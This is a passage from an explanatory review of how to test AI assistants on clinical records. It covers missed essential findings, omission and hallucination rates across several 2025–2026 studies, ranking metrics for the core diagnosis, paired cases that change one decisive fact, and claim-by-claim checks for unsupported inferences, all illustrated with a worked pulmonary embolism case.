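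Some findings are essential only in comparison with an earlier value. In the worked case, an oxygen saturation of 88% would be alarming if it had been 95% a month ago, but much less so if the patient's usual value was 89%. *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) tested models on patients followed through several stages of a hospital stay, and sorted 200 errors by hand into five types. One type, "Failure to Detect Subtle but Critical Changes", covers errors of this kind, including missing a slight change in a laboratory result that should have altered the diagnosis or treatment. The models included GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are not current.

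The category doesn't show whether the model missed the change in oxygen saturation or detected it and classed it as harmless. A tester can learn more by keeping today's saturation at 88% and changing only the earlier value. If the assessment stays the same whether the patient's usual saturation is 89% or 95%, the model probably isn't using the comparison.

Models can miss findings even in a single document. Li, Deslandes and colleagues (*Who Fails Where?*, January 2026) had three small models fill in a 185-field form from each of 49 ultrasound reports about endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. The best model, gpt-oss:20b, filled in 86.0% of the fields correctly, compared with 98.4% for a human research assistant. That is about 26 errors per report for the model and 3 for the human. These figures count wrong entries as errors and correctly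 blank fields as successes, so they don't measure recall, the share of reported findings that the model captured.

The human and the model also made different kinds of errors. The human mostly made data-entry mistakes, such as reading a three-dimensional measurement correctly but not splitting it across three boxes. The model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, but only 77.3% of categories, where omissions, negations and medical terms caused errors. When Li and colleagues named the seven most clinically important fields in the prompt, mean accuracy rose from 87.0% to 88.8%, a small gain compared with the variation between reports.

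### Findings used but left out of the answer

Suppose the assistant ranks pulmonary embolism first but doesn't mention the calf finding in the nurse's note. If deleting the note lowers embolism's rank, the note influenced the diagnosis. The omission still matters because the doctor may not examine the leg and can't see how strong the case for a clot is. If the ranking stays the same, the tester can't conclude that the model didn't use the calf finding, since the recent operation might be enough to keep embolism first. The tester should therefore delete each finding separately and then both together.

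If the assistant is asked afterwards whether the record mentions a swollen leg, a correct reply would show that the model can find the note when prompted, but not that it used the note in its first answer.

Changing a model's instructions can show whether it is leaving out facts that it is able to report. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tried 18 ways of turning the same 25 consultation transcripts into notes. Doctors checked the notes using annotation software called CREOLA. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. One new prompt used a different template and told the model to be highly detailed and include all important negative findings. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and minor ones from 114 to 74. Because the transcripts were the same, the model must have been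 able to report at least some of the facts it had left out before.

Another change instead increased errors. When the model listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note, major omissions rose from 24 with the earlier prompt to 47, and major invented statements rose from 4 to 25. Fox and colleagues found that listing the facts first helped model graders detect omissions, but when a model writes a note from such a list, any fact missing from the list is likely to be missing from the note.

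### Why omission rates range from 3% to 79%

Across all 18 of their experiments, Asgari and colleagues reported an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. The doctors found 191 hallucinations, or statements without support in the transcript, among 12,999 sentences in the notes, and 1,712 omissions among 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. The denominator of the omission rate therefore includes many sentences that contain nothing that belongs in a note. The average transcript had 110 sentences, and the average note omitted 3.8 of them. If only 30 of the 110 had contained clinically relevant facts, the omission rate for those sentences would have been about 13%.

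The counts are easier to compare. The 450 notes had 286 major omissions, or roughly two for every three notes, and 84 major hallucinations. A major omission is also similar to a missed essential finding, because both are defined by whether leaving the information out could change the diagnosis or the next steps in care. The study dates from May 2025, so its rates don't describe current models.

In *Synthetic Hospital* (September 2026), Park, Chen and Dettmers found much higher omission rates. They built 1,268 artificial patients by joining related medical exam questions into records with several visits, then tested ten models on 200 of them. In summaries of the whole patient, the models omitted between 45% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 62% (Gemma 3) of the findings in the answer key. In summaries for a particular specialty, they omitted between 47% (Opus 4.6) and 79% (Llama 4 Scout). GPT 5.3 omitted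 51% in whole-patient summaries and 59% in specialty ones, and Gemini 3.1 omitted 50% and 61%, respectively. Invented findings were rare, at less than 1% in whole-patient summaries and at most 3.8% in specialty ones.

The key for a whole-patient summary contains up to 20 findings that a language model labelled as important to the original exam questions, but the prompt asks for the patient's current problems and the course of the illness. A good summary could therefore score badly, so the results don't show that these models miss half of all essential findings. For example, one patient had a perforated appendix, then a diabetic crisis, and most recently respiratory failure. The key includes rebound tenderness from the appendicitis and ketones in the urine from the diabetic crisis, but it reaches its limit of 20 before it gets to any finding from the respiratory failure.

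The doctors' results suggest the same problem. Seven physicians who summarised 13 of the patients averaged an F1 score of 0.05, while the ten models scored between 0.39 and 0.55. When listing the patients' diagnoses, the physicians averaged 0.66, and the best scored 0.89, above every model. They could evidently read the records but didn't write the kind of summary that scores well against the key.

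In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (September 2026), Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues used real and much longer records, from 68 Stanford patients with a median of 400 notes each. A language model wrote questions that a doctor might ask when admitting the patient, along with answers drawn from earlier notes, and physicians checked them. On the 508 questions that remained, recall ranged from 28% to 78% depending on the model and how it received the record. When given as many recent notes as would fit, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 78%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73% and GPT 5.4 72%. In a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers were faithful to the record.

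Cahoon and colleagues also found that grading against a single reference answer makes models look worse than they are, because clinicians differ on what a good answer should include. Some of the 22% that Opus 4.7 missed would therefore not matter to every doctor.

| Source | Material | What counts | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | One consultation | Relevant sentences left out, as a share of all transcript sentences | 3.45% |
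| Cahoon and colleagues | Hundreds of notes | Facts missing from the answer to a specific question | 22–72% |
| Park and colleagues | Several visits | Up to 20 key findings missing from a whole-patient summary | 45–62% |
| Park and colleagues | Several visits | Relevant findings missing from a specialty summary | 47–79% |

The different denominators alone explain much of the gap between the first row and the others. The tasks also differ. A note of one consultation should contain most of what was medically relevant, but a summary of several years has to leave most things out, so its score depends on whether the model includes the same information as the key. Record length probably adds to the omissions, but these studies can't show how much because they also used different models and keys.

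### Is search the limiting factor?

Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, argue that clinicians and researchers worry too much about invented statements and too little about missing information. An assistant can link each statement to its source so that a doctor can check whether the record supports it, but it can't provide a link for a fact it left out. To check fully for omissions, the doctor would have to read the whole record, which defeats the purpose of the assistant. In an ongoing interview study, all eight clinicians interviewed so far raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had seriously considered omissions until the interviewer brought them up.

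Roberts and colleagues expect invented statements to become less of a problem while search tools continue to miss relevant notes, because language models have improved very quickly and the core methods for searching text have improved slowly. In a 2020 competition to search research on COVID-19, a basic system from the 1960s won the first round, although newer methods pulled ahead once there was data to tune them. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge knowing of no large study of how much harm missed notes cause.

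The evidence supports the first part of the argument. Park and colleagues found far more omissions than inventions, as did Cahoon and colleagues. Asgari and colleagues found more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

The claim that search will be the limiting factor has much weaker support. Asgari and colleagues' model had the whole transcript and Li and colleagues' models had the whole report, yet models in both studies left things out. Xiang and colleagues' models did worse with the full history, even though they didn't have to search for the evidence. Cahoon and colleagues' results also weaken the claim. For 445 of their 508 questions, all the evidence was within the most recent 180,000 tokens, which every model could take in at once. Even if Opus 4.7 had missed every fact for the other 63 questions, that would explain only about 12 of the 22 percentage points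 it lost.

Search also performed well in direct comparisons. In Cahoon and colleagues' test, dense retrieval, which looks for passages similar in meaning to the query, gave models recall at least as high as the most recent notes did, with 69% fewer tokens. The results in *ClinTraceBench* (2026) are slightly less favourable to search. With four models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full record gave the best overall accuracy on 6,271 questions, but dense retrieval was competitive and cheaper. Compressing the record into a shorter memory caused other problems, including lost links between findings and diagnoses.

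Letting the model run its own searches has had mixed results. It lowered Opus 4.7's recall by 8 percentage points in Cahoon and colleagues' test, but Xiang and colleagues got their best results from a model that first identified the decision and then looked for the evidence needed to make it. In Park and colleagues' study, GPT 5.3 produced better diagnosis lists when it searched the record itself than when it was given the relevant material (0.84 against 0.71), but its summaries were worse (0.14 against 0.34). Search was not the main cause of the worse summaries, because most of the drop also appeared when the model was given the material and worked in several steps.

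Park and colleagues conclude that models are better at locating evidence than at using it, but their retrieval scores only weakly support this. On average, at least 74% of each model's five top-ranked passages were relevant. About 71% of all passages in the collection counted as relevant, so choosing five at random would have scored almost as well. The measure also excludes relevant passages outside the top five, which are the ones that matter for a missed finding.

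Roberts and colleagues' case is strongest for open-ended diagnosis. Cahoon and colleagues' questions told the search tool what to look for. When a doctor asks only why a patient is breathless, the model has to suspect a clot before it would search the record for a hip replacement. These long-record results also don't settle what the newest models can do, because Cahoon, Xiang, Park and their colleagues did not test GPT-6-Astra, Claude-Opus-5.5 or Gemini-4-Argon, all of which Zhu and colleagues tested in consultations.

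Researchers have also made progress on detecting omissions without a complete manual review. Fox and colleagues built their fact-listing method into a pipeline that raised false alarms on 2.7% of good notes. Among the real notes with a confirmed omission that it flagged, it correctly identified the missing fact in three-quarters. Lin and Welch (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a detector on hospital summaries that clinicians had written before language models were in wide use, so it could learn which facts clinicians considered worth including. In a study of 5,000 admissions, it was better than a prompted language model at predicting which sentences mattered. Checking a summary took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

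A detector trained this way will also learn clinicians' habits. If doctors rarely copied nurses' observations into their summaries, the detector could treat the note about the swollen calf as unimportant. Testers should plant such findings in records and check whether the detector flags summaries that omit them.

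## Testing whether the core diagnosis is ranked first

An assistant that reports every essential finding can still rank a COPD flare-up above the embolism. If a tester marked the list only as right or wrong, the mark would combine four different problems:

| Problem | Example for the worked case |
|---|---|
| The core diagnosis is absent | 1. COPD flare-up; 2. pneumonia; 3. heart failure |
| The core diagnosis is too low | 1. COPD flare-up; 2. pneumonia; 3. pulmonary embolism |
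| The list has no clear first choice | "Consider heart failure, anaemia, COPD flare-up, pulmonary embolism, anxiety or pneumonia" |
| The answer splits or merges diagnoses | 1. clot in the leg; 2. pulmonary embolism |

If the embolism is absent, the model may never have received the essential findings, or may have failed to connect them. If the embolism comes third, the model produced the diagnosis but gave the evidence for it too little weight. A long list with no order leaves the ranking to the doctor. The split answer is the least serious error because the leg clot and the embolism are parts of the same illness, but a strict grader would still mark it wrong for putting the embolism second. An answer can also merge two conditions, as in "COPD flare-up with pulmonary embolism", without making clear which one should direct the plan. The answer key should state in advance how to score each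 of these answers.

Ranking errors occur even in tidy exam-style cases. *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes* (2025) tested AI models on ten cases. Google's Gemini lost points because it sometimes listed the right diagnosis only as an alternative, and GPT-4o mini sometimes did the same. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, and both models are now old.

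### Top-1 accuracy, top-k accuracy and reciprocal rank

Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the core diagnosis comes first. Top-k accuracy is the percentage in which it appears anywhere in the first k places, so top-3 accuracy covers the first three. Reciprocal rank gives partial credit according to position:

reciprocal rank = 1 ÷ position of the core diagnosis (or 0 if it is absent)

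The list "COPD flare-up, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism" fails top-1, passes top-3 and has a reciprocal rank of 1/3. Moving the embolism to second place would raise the reciprocal rank to 1/2, but the list would still fail top-1.

Testers usually average the reciprocal rank over all cases, which can hide large differences between assistants. Suppose one assistant ranks the core diagnosis first in half of its cases and omits it in the other half, while another ranks it second every time. Both have a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5. Their top-1 accuracies are 50% and 0%, yet a doctor who reads the whole list would be safer with the second assistant. Testers should therefore publish how often the core diagnosis appeared at each rank and how often it was absent.

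Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RareLens*, reported enough detail to separate low rankings from absent diagnoses. They gave models 8,567 cases of rare disease, first with only the patient's details and history and then with laboratory and imaging results. Their own system, which combines the answers of several models, did best, with a top-1 accuracy of 65.5% before the test results and 88.4% after. The strongest single model was GPT-5:

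| Information given to GPT-5 | Right diagnosis first | Second to fifth | Not in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's details and history | 57.1% | 15.2% | 27.7% |
| Laboratory and imaging results added | 81.0% | 10.9% | 8.1% |

With the history alone, about a third of GPT-5's failures were diagnoses that it listed too low, and once it had the test results, more than half were. The test results helped GPT-5 more with naming the disease than with ranking it first. The diseases were rare and GPT-5 is no longer current, so the percentages won't apply to ordinary patients or newer models.

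Chen and colleagues also found that when two models listed the same diagnosis, they placed it 1.7 positions apart on average. A one-place difference on a single case therefore means little.

Top-k accuracy, like recall, favours assistants that list more diagnoses, so the fairest test is to have every assistant rank the same number of diagnoses, starting with its leading one.

### Why must-not-miss diagnoses need their own check

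All of these measures score only the rank of the core diagnosis. Suppose the invented patient had not had an operation, both calves were normal and the sputum had turned green. The core diagnosis would then be a COPD flare-up, and the list "COPD flare-up, pneumonia, heart failure" would get full marks on every ranking measure. But the list omits pulmonary embolism and collapsed lung, which a doctor treating this patient should still consider.

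The tester should therefore check separately whether the answer names each must-not-miss diagnosis and either explains how to rule it out or gives the finding that already does. The diagnosis's position shouldn't affect this check, because an unlikely disease belongs low on the list even if it is dangerous. If testers gave extra ranking points for dangerous diseases, an assistant could score well by putting pulmonary embolism first for every breathless patient, and many of those patients would have unnecessary scans.

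### Secondary findings that crowd out the core diagnosis

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Lung-R1*, built a language model for lung disease and tested it alongside 18 other models on 300 hospital records. They then sorted 232 mismatches between the answers and the reference diagnoses by hand:

| Type of mismatch | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym for the reference diagnosis | 83 | 36% |
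| Over-long list: no clear main diagnosis, or too many secondary conditions | 79 | 34% |
| Missed core diagnosis | 58 | 25% |
| Split or merged diagnoses | 10 | 4% |
| Wrong inference from partly recognised evidence | 2 | 1% |

The synonym mismatches are a grading problem and don't affect the patient. Without them, 149 mismatches remain, of which 53% are over-long lists and 39% are missed core diagnoses. Zeng and colleagues note that synonyms and over-long lists together make up 70% of all mismatches, and take this to suggest that many were not complete diagnostic failures. That is fair for the synonyms but less reassuring for the long lists, because a doctor who receives five diagnoses with no leading one still has to do the hardest part of the work, which is choosing among them. The over-long category also combines lists that have no main diagnosis with lists that have one but add too much,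 so it can't be used to tell how often a secondary diagnosis came first.

Zeng and colleagues give one case in full. The patient had been feverish and short of breath for 13 days and had twice needed a breathing tube. A chest scan showed signs of infection, partly collapsed areas of lung and small collections of fluid around the lungs. The reference diagnosis was severe pneumonia.

Qwen2.5-7B listed only two secondary findings, high blood pressure in the lung arteries and the fluid, and left out the pneumonia. ClinicalGPT-R1 listed the collapsed areas first and "possible infection" third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put "pulmonary infection" first but omitted its severity and followed it with four secondary findings. The 7-billion-parameter version of Lung-R1 answered "severe pneumonia" and "pulmonary infection".

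The scores for this case are a good reason to record the core diagnosis's position in each list. GPT-5.1 gave almost the same list as Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same order, but got 4 out of 5 while Claude got 3. A rule that checks only the first diagnosis would have scored them the same. Qwen2.5-7B, which didn't mention an infection, got 2, and ClinicalGPT-R1 got 1. The testers would first have to decide whether "pulmonary infection" is close enough to "severe pneumonia". Since severity affects how urgently the patient needs treatment and where, the answer key should probably require it.

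The results for all 300 records also illustrate why recall is a poor guide to ranking. GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named 88% of the reference diagnoses, but only 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers scored 4 or more out of 5, compared with 62% of Claude's. Over-long lists are a likely reason, because adding wrong diagnoses doesn't lower recall.

### Did 21 models really fail 80% of the time?

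*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) provides the best-known evidence against models' differential diagnoses. During 2025, Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 published teaching cases. Each case unfolded in stages, with questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

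Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reported that every model failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time but reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time.

The scoring rule makes the 80% figure much less alarming. The teaching cases asked for every option that applied, and an answer failed unless it included all the correct options and none of the wrong ones. Suppose a question has ten possible conditions and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10) and fail the other 80%. On a final-diagnosis question that needs one judgement, the same accuracy would give a failure rate of 15%.

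The press release probably also mixed two scoring rules. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* reports a failure rate of less than 40% for final diagnoses, but accuracy above 90% would normally be reported as a failure rate of less than 10%. The 90% figure more likely comes from a measure that gave partial credit.

Rao and colleagues' summary score, called PrIME-LLM, confirms that the differentials earned a lot of partial credit. They plotted each model's accuracy in five areas on a radar chart and divided the area of the resulting shape by the largest possible area. This is equivalent to multiplying each accuracy by its neighbour's and averaging the five products. With 20% for the differential and perfect accuracy everywhere else, the score would be:

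(0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.68

Grok 4 scored 0.78, so its accuracy on differentials must have been well above 20%. In the study's statistical model, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions, so if it averaged somewhat more than 90% on final diagnoses, it averaged somewhat more than 70% on differentials. The AI models had a real weakness at this stage, but their lists were incomplete or contained an extra condition far more often than they were useless.

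PrIME-LLM scores also exaggerate the differences between models, because multiplying accuracies together lowers weaker models' scores more. A model with an accuracy of 0.90 in every area would score 0.81, and one with 0.81 in every area would score 0.66. This largely explains why overall accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90 while PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78.

In the worked case, the all-or-nothing rule would fail an answer that ranked the embolism first but left out heart failure, just as it would fail one that left out the embolism. The questions also didn't ask for a ranking, so the 80% figure can't show how often a model ranked a secondary diagnosis above the core one.

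Rao and colleagues attribute the weak differentials to premature closure, an error doctors also make, which means settling on one diagnosis before ruling out the others. This is plausible, but the failure rate can't establish it, because a model also fails if it lists too many conditions. A direct test would count the diagnoses left on the list at each stage and check whether the model had dropped the correct diagnosis. Testers should also check whether the model changes its confidence too much when new evidence arrives.

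Other features of the study could have raised or lowered the scores. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered some scores. The cases were public, so some models may have seen them in training. One medical student graded each answer. No doctors took the same test, so nobody knows how often they would have met the all-or-nothing rule.

### Tests in which models did better than doctors

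Two 2026 studies in *Science* report much more favourable results. On October 22, Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a program that directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors. The panel proposes diagnoses and chooses tests that could tell them apart. Each case starts with a short summary, and another model releases further findings only if MAI-DxO requests them.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that, on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

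This is strong evidence on ranking because MAI-DxO had to commit to a final diagnosis, which makes its score close to top-1 accuracy. It also started with very little information, the situation in which Rao and colleagues' models did worst. A system that keeps several diagnoses open and looks for evidence to distinguish them can evidently do very well.

The comparison with doctors is less reliable for the hardest cases because hospitals normally give these to specialists or teams, as TechCrunch pointed out and a Korean news report repeated (박, 2026, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). The journal's cases also tend to have one unusual answer, whereas secondary diagnoses cause most trouble in patients with several common conditions. The emergency cases are probably a better guide to those patients. Both sets used simulated patients, and the study didn't establish what would happen to real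 ones, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. A score for the final diagnosis also doesn't measure how often MAI-DxO had the wrong leading diagnosis partway through and ordered tests because of it.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published on April 30 by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, included real patients. It tested OpenAI's o1 in five experiments against a baseline of hundreds of physicians, then compared second opinions from o1 and from doctors on randomly selected emergency patients, according to the abstract reprinted by Medical Brief. In early emergency cases, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it 67% of the time, compared with about 50% to 55% for physicians (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*).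 The team did not tidy the patients' records first, so the model worked from the same messy information a doctor would.

Rao and colleagues also tested o1, so the same model failed most of the differential questions in their study and beat doctors in Brodeur and colleagues' study. Much of the contradiction comes from how the studies scored answers. Rao and colleagues required a complete list with nothing extra. In one of their experiments, Brodeur and colleagues used 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and checked whether o1's differential included the correct diagnosis, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). An answer to the worked case that listed an embolism fourth and omitted heart failure would fail under Rao and colleagues' scoring but pass under Brodeur and colleagues'.

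Inclusion in the list is also an easier standard than first place, and "very close" leaves some room for judgement. But Brodeur and colleagues included a comparison with doctors, which Rao and colleagues did not, and o1 is now an old model. The two *Science* studies make it hard to argue that language models in general can't diagnose from incomplete information, but they are weaker evidence that a good diagnosis comes with a good plan. In Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), the research team warns that a model could get the top diagnosis right and still make unnecessary suggestions.

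### Changing one decisive fact

A model may rank the right diagnosis first because of the evidence or because that diagnosis is common in similar patients. Paired cases can help distinguish the two. The tester writes a case, changes one decisive fact so that a different diagnosis becomes correct, and checks whether the model's first choice changes too.

To build such a pair from the worked case, the tester could remove the hip replacement from both versions. In one version, both calves are normal and a COPD flare-up is the most likely explanation. In the other, one calf is swollen and tender, and the embolism should rank first. An assistant that answers "COPD flare-up" both times gets the first version right but fails to account for the swollen calf in the second.

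Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026), in *MamaBench*, published 217 such pairs in July. Three clinicians wrote them about pregnancy, childbirth and children's illnesses, in the words a patient or parent might use. They changed as few details as possible, for example by replacing a symptom, making it more severe, altering its timing or adding another illness. Their main measure is the "bias trap rate", which is the percentage of pairs with a correct answer to the original case in which the model then got the changed case wrong. These are the results for the models without a search tool:

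| Model | Original case right | Bias trap rate | Both cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% |

Accuracy on the original cases was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than accuracy on both cases in a pair, a gap that Adewuyi and colleagues emphasise. Some gap is expected, because getting two cases right is harder than getting one right, even if they are unrelated. A model that answers 77.4% of unrelated cases correctly would get two right about 60% of the time, and GPT-5.4 got both right in 57.6% of pairs. The same calculation gives 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 60.8%. Kimi K2.5 fell further short, scoring 45.6% instead of 58%.

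The bias trap rate doesn't isolate diagnostic fixation either, which the researchers define as repeating the original diagnosis after the decisive fact has changed. The rate counts every wrong answer to the changed case. Their detailed counts for GPT-4o, an older model that they tested with their own search method, suggest that the distinction matters. GPT-4o got the changed case right in 64% of the pairs where it had got the original right (107 of 167) and in 64% of those where it had got the original wrong (32 of 50). If getting the original right had made the model fixate, the first percentage would probably have been lower. The changed cases may simply have been harder. Testers can measure fixation directly by counting how many wrong answers repeat the original diagnosis.

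Some ranking errors begin as missed findings. Of the 113 failures that Adewuyi and colleagues sorted by cause, 49% involved missed critical information. Search tools can contribute, because the two versions of a case are so similar that an ordinary search returns nearly the same medical guidance for both. The researchers' method searches for guidance on individual details the first search did not cover and gives the model more detailed instructions. It reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias trap rate from 25.8% to 20.3%, or about ten fewer failed pairs.

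### Scoring the order of several problems

Some patients have two or three problems that need attention on the same day, and the rank of a single core diagnosis doesn't show whether the assistant ordered them sensibly. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores problem prioritisation from 0 to 3, separately from the differential diagnosis and the final conclusion. A long answer can then earn full marks for its facts but lose marks for giving a minor problem too much attention.

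For the worked case, testers could define the four levels like this:

| Score | Illustrative standard |
|---|---|
| 3 | The embolism clearly leads, and the assistant treats COPD as a condition that affects the plan |
| 2 | The embolism comes first, but minor problems get nearly as much attention |
| 1 | The embolism appears below the COPD flare-up or in an unranked list |
| 0 | The embolism is absent |

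Bokov and colleagues used 300 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians rated answers to 110 of them, and the researchers used those ratings to calibrate a model grader, which scored answers to the other 190. Eight models each wrote opinions in the roles of different specialists and then combined them into a joint report. When the opinions followed a set structure, the joint report scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria applied to both, and prioritisation was among those that improved most. GPT-5.6-Sol scored best on every component.

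The improvement may not be due to discussion between simulated specialists. Writing several opinions and revising a joint report takes much more computation than writing one opinion, and a single model might improve as much if it could also revise its answer. A fair comparison would give the single model and the simulated specialists the same amount of computation.

Scoring prioritisation also takes more judgement than recording a diagnosis's position in a list. Two graders can easily disagree about whether a paragraph on COPD gives it "nearly as much attention" as the embolism. Testers who use such a scale should report the graders' kappa for that criterion separately and also record the core diagnosis's position.

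## Testing for inferences the record does not support

An assistant that ranks pulmonary embolism first in the worked case is making an inference, because the record never mentions an embolism. Diagnosis always requires inference. A test that rejected every statement without matching words in the record would catch the unsupported claim "no history of blood clots", but it would also reject the correct diagnosis. The tester needs a way to tell which inferences the evidence justifies.

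### Where justified inference ends

An inference is justified if the findings in the record, combined with accepted medical knowledge, make it at least as likely as the assistant's wording implies. The recent hip operation, swollen calf, fast heart rate and low oxygen justify "pulmonary embolism is the most likely cause", but the scan would have to confirm the diagnosis before the assistant could justifiably write "the patient has a pulmonary embolism".

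Whether the evidence supports a diagnosis also depends on when the assistant makes it. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (July 2026) published a test built from 154,834 emergency visits that ended in hospital admission. They had a language model compare 242,729 diagnoses recorded for those visits with the written evidence available at admission. The model classed a diagnosis as supported if a specific finding, such as a scan report or blood result, directly backed it. It classed a diagnosis as partially supported if the evidence was only indirect, such as a related medicine the patient took at home, and as unsupported if the diagnosis depended on information that arrived later or was held in another hospital's files.

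The shares were 33%, 37% and 30%, respectively. Nearly a third of the recorded diagnoses had no basis in the written evidence at admission. The doctors had examined the patients, so they may have had good grounds for some of these diagnoses. But an assistant with only the record could only have guessed at them, even if it guessed correctly.

Unsupported inference takes five forms, which need different tests:

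| Form | Example for the worked case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | "Sharp chest pain on breathing in", which nobody recorded | Look for the passage |
| "Not recorded" turned into "absent" | "No history of blood clots" | Compare a silent record with one that rules out earlier clots |
| "Possible" turned into "definite" | A scan request asks "?PE", and the assistant lists pulmonary embolism as an established diagnosis | Compare the certainty of the passage and the answer |
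| Conclusion held against contrary evidence | The scan shows no clot in the lungs, but the assistant still ranks embolism first | Add the contrary result and run the case again |
| Stated reason that did not drive the answer | The assistant cites the calf but took the diagnosis from a referral letter | Remove the calf or the letter and run the case again |

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The tester splits the assistant's answer into claims that each contain one fact, then links each claim to any relevant passages in the record. Because an assistant can cite a real passage that doesn't justify what it wrote, the tester also labels each claim "supported" if the passages justify it, "contradicted" if they conflict with it, or "not addressed" if the record has nothing on the matter. Finally, the tester compares the claim's certainty and timing with the record.

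Here is the procedure applied to an answer with 12 claims:

| Claim | Evidence in the record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has COPD | List of conditions | Supported |
| Breathlessness has been worse for two days | Today's history | Supported |
| Heart rate is 112 | Today's measurements | Supported |
| Oxygen saturation is 88% | Today's measurements | Supported |
| There is no fever | Today's measurements | Supported |
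| The sputum has not changed | Today's history | Supported |
| The patient had a hip replacement three weeks ago | Surgeon's letter | Supported |
| One calf is swollen and tender | Nurse's note | Supported |
| Pulmonary embolism is the most likely cause | Letter, note and measurements together | Supported |
| There is a clot in the leg | Nurse's note | Too certain: the note supports "probably" |
| The patient has taken a blood thinner since the operation | None | Not addressed |
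| The patient has no history of blood clots | None | Not addressed |

Nine of the 12 claims are supported, so the precision is 75%. The answer would get full marks for including all six essential findings and for ranking the core diagnosis first, so only the claim-by-claim check catches the three unsupported claims.

The claim about the blood thinner is easy to invent, because patients often take one after a hip replacement. A doctor who believes the claim may think a clot is less likely. If the answer had given a temperature of 39°C, the label would be "contradicted", because the measurements show no fever.

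"No history of blood clots" is unsupported because nothing in the record rules out an earlier clot. A grader who checks only for conflicts with the record will miss the error. The tester can check for it with three versions of the record. If the first has no entry on earlier clots, the assistant should write "the record does not mention earlier clots". If the second has a doctor's note that the patient has never had a clot, it should write "no previous clots". If the third mentions a clot ten years ago, it should write "a clot ten years ago". An assistant that writes "no previous clots" for both of the first two versions is treating a missing entry as evidence that the patient never had a clot.

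The lack of an entry in the record is sometimes evidence that something did not happen. If the record included a completed pre-operative form with a section for listing all earlier clots, and no clots were listed there, "no known history" would be reasonable. The answer key should name any such documents in advance.

The percentage also depends on how the tester counts claims. If "swollen" and "tender" are separate claims, the precision rises to 10 out of 13, or 77%. If the assistant added a dozen true but trivial facts to the original count, the precision would rise to 21 out of 24, or 88%, with the same three errors. Testers should therefore also report the number of unsupported claims per answer. General fact-checking methods such as FActScore also split text into claims and check each one, and Jiang and colleagues point out that such methods can't detect whether a necessary claim is missing.

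Park and colleagues found a low rate of invented findings, and Zeng and colleagues found few wrong inferences, but these results cover only part of the problem. Neither figure would necessarily include a case where an assistant reported a "possible" embolism as definite.

### Why a ban on inference would lose diagnoses

Restricting an assistant to diagnoses written in the record, to prevent unsupported inferences, could also exclude many that the evidence directly supports. Li, Guo and colleagues classed a supported diagnosis as explicit if its title, or every important word in it, appeared in the record, and as implicit otherwise. Only 43% were explicit, so the restriction could exclude up to 57% of the supported diagnoses. The true share would be somewhat smaller, because the word match counted paraphrases as implicit.

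Current models appear to be much worse at recovering implicit diagnoses than explicit ones. Models without extra training for the task recovered 37% to 65% of the explicit diagnoses. The general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, recovered 9% to 31% of the implicit ones, and three small medical models recovered 3% to 6%. A clinician working from the same written information recovered 45% of the explicit diagnoses and 48% of the implicit ones. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the hospital's own cases recovered 74% and 56%.

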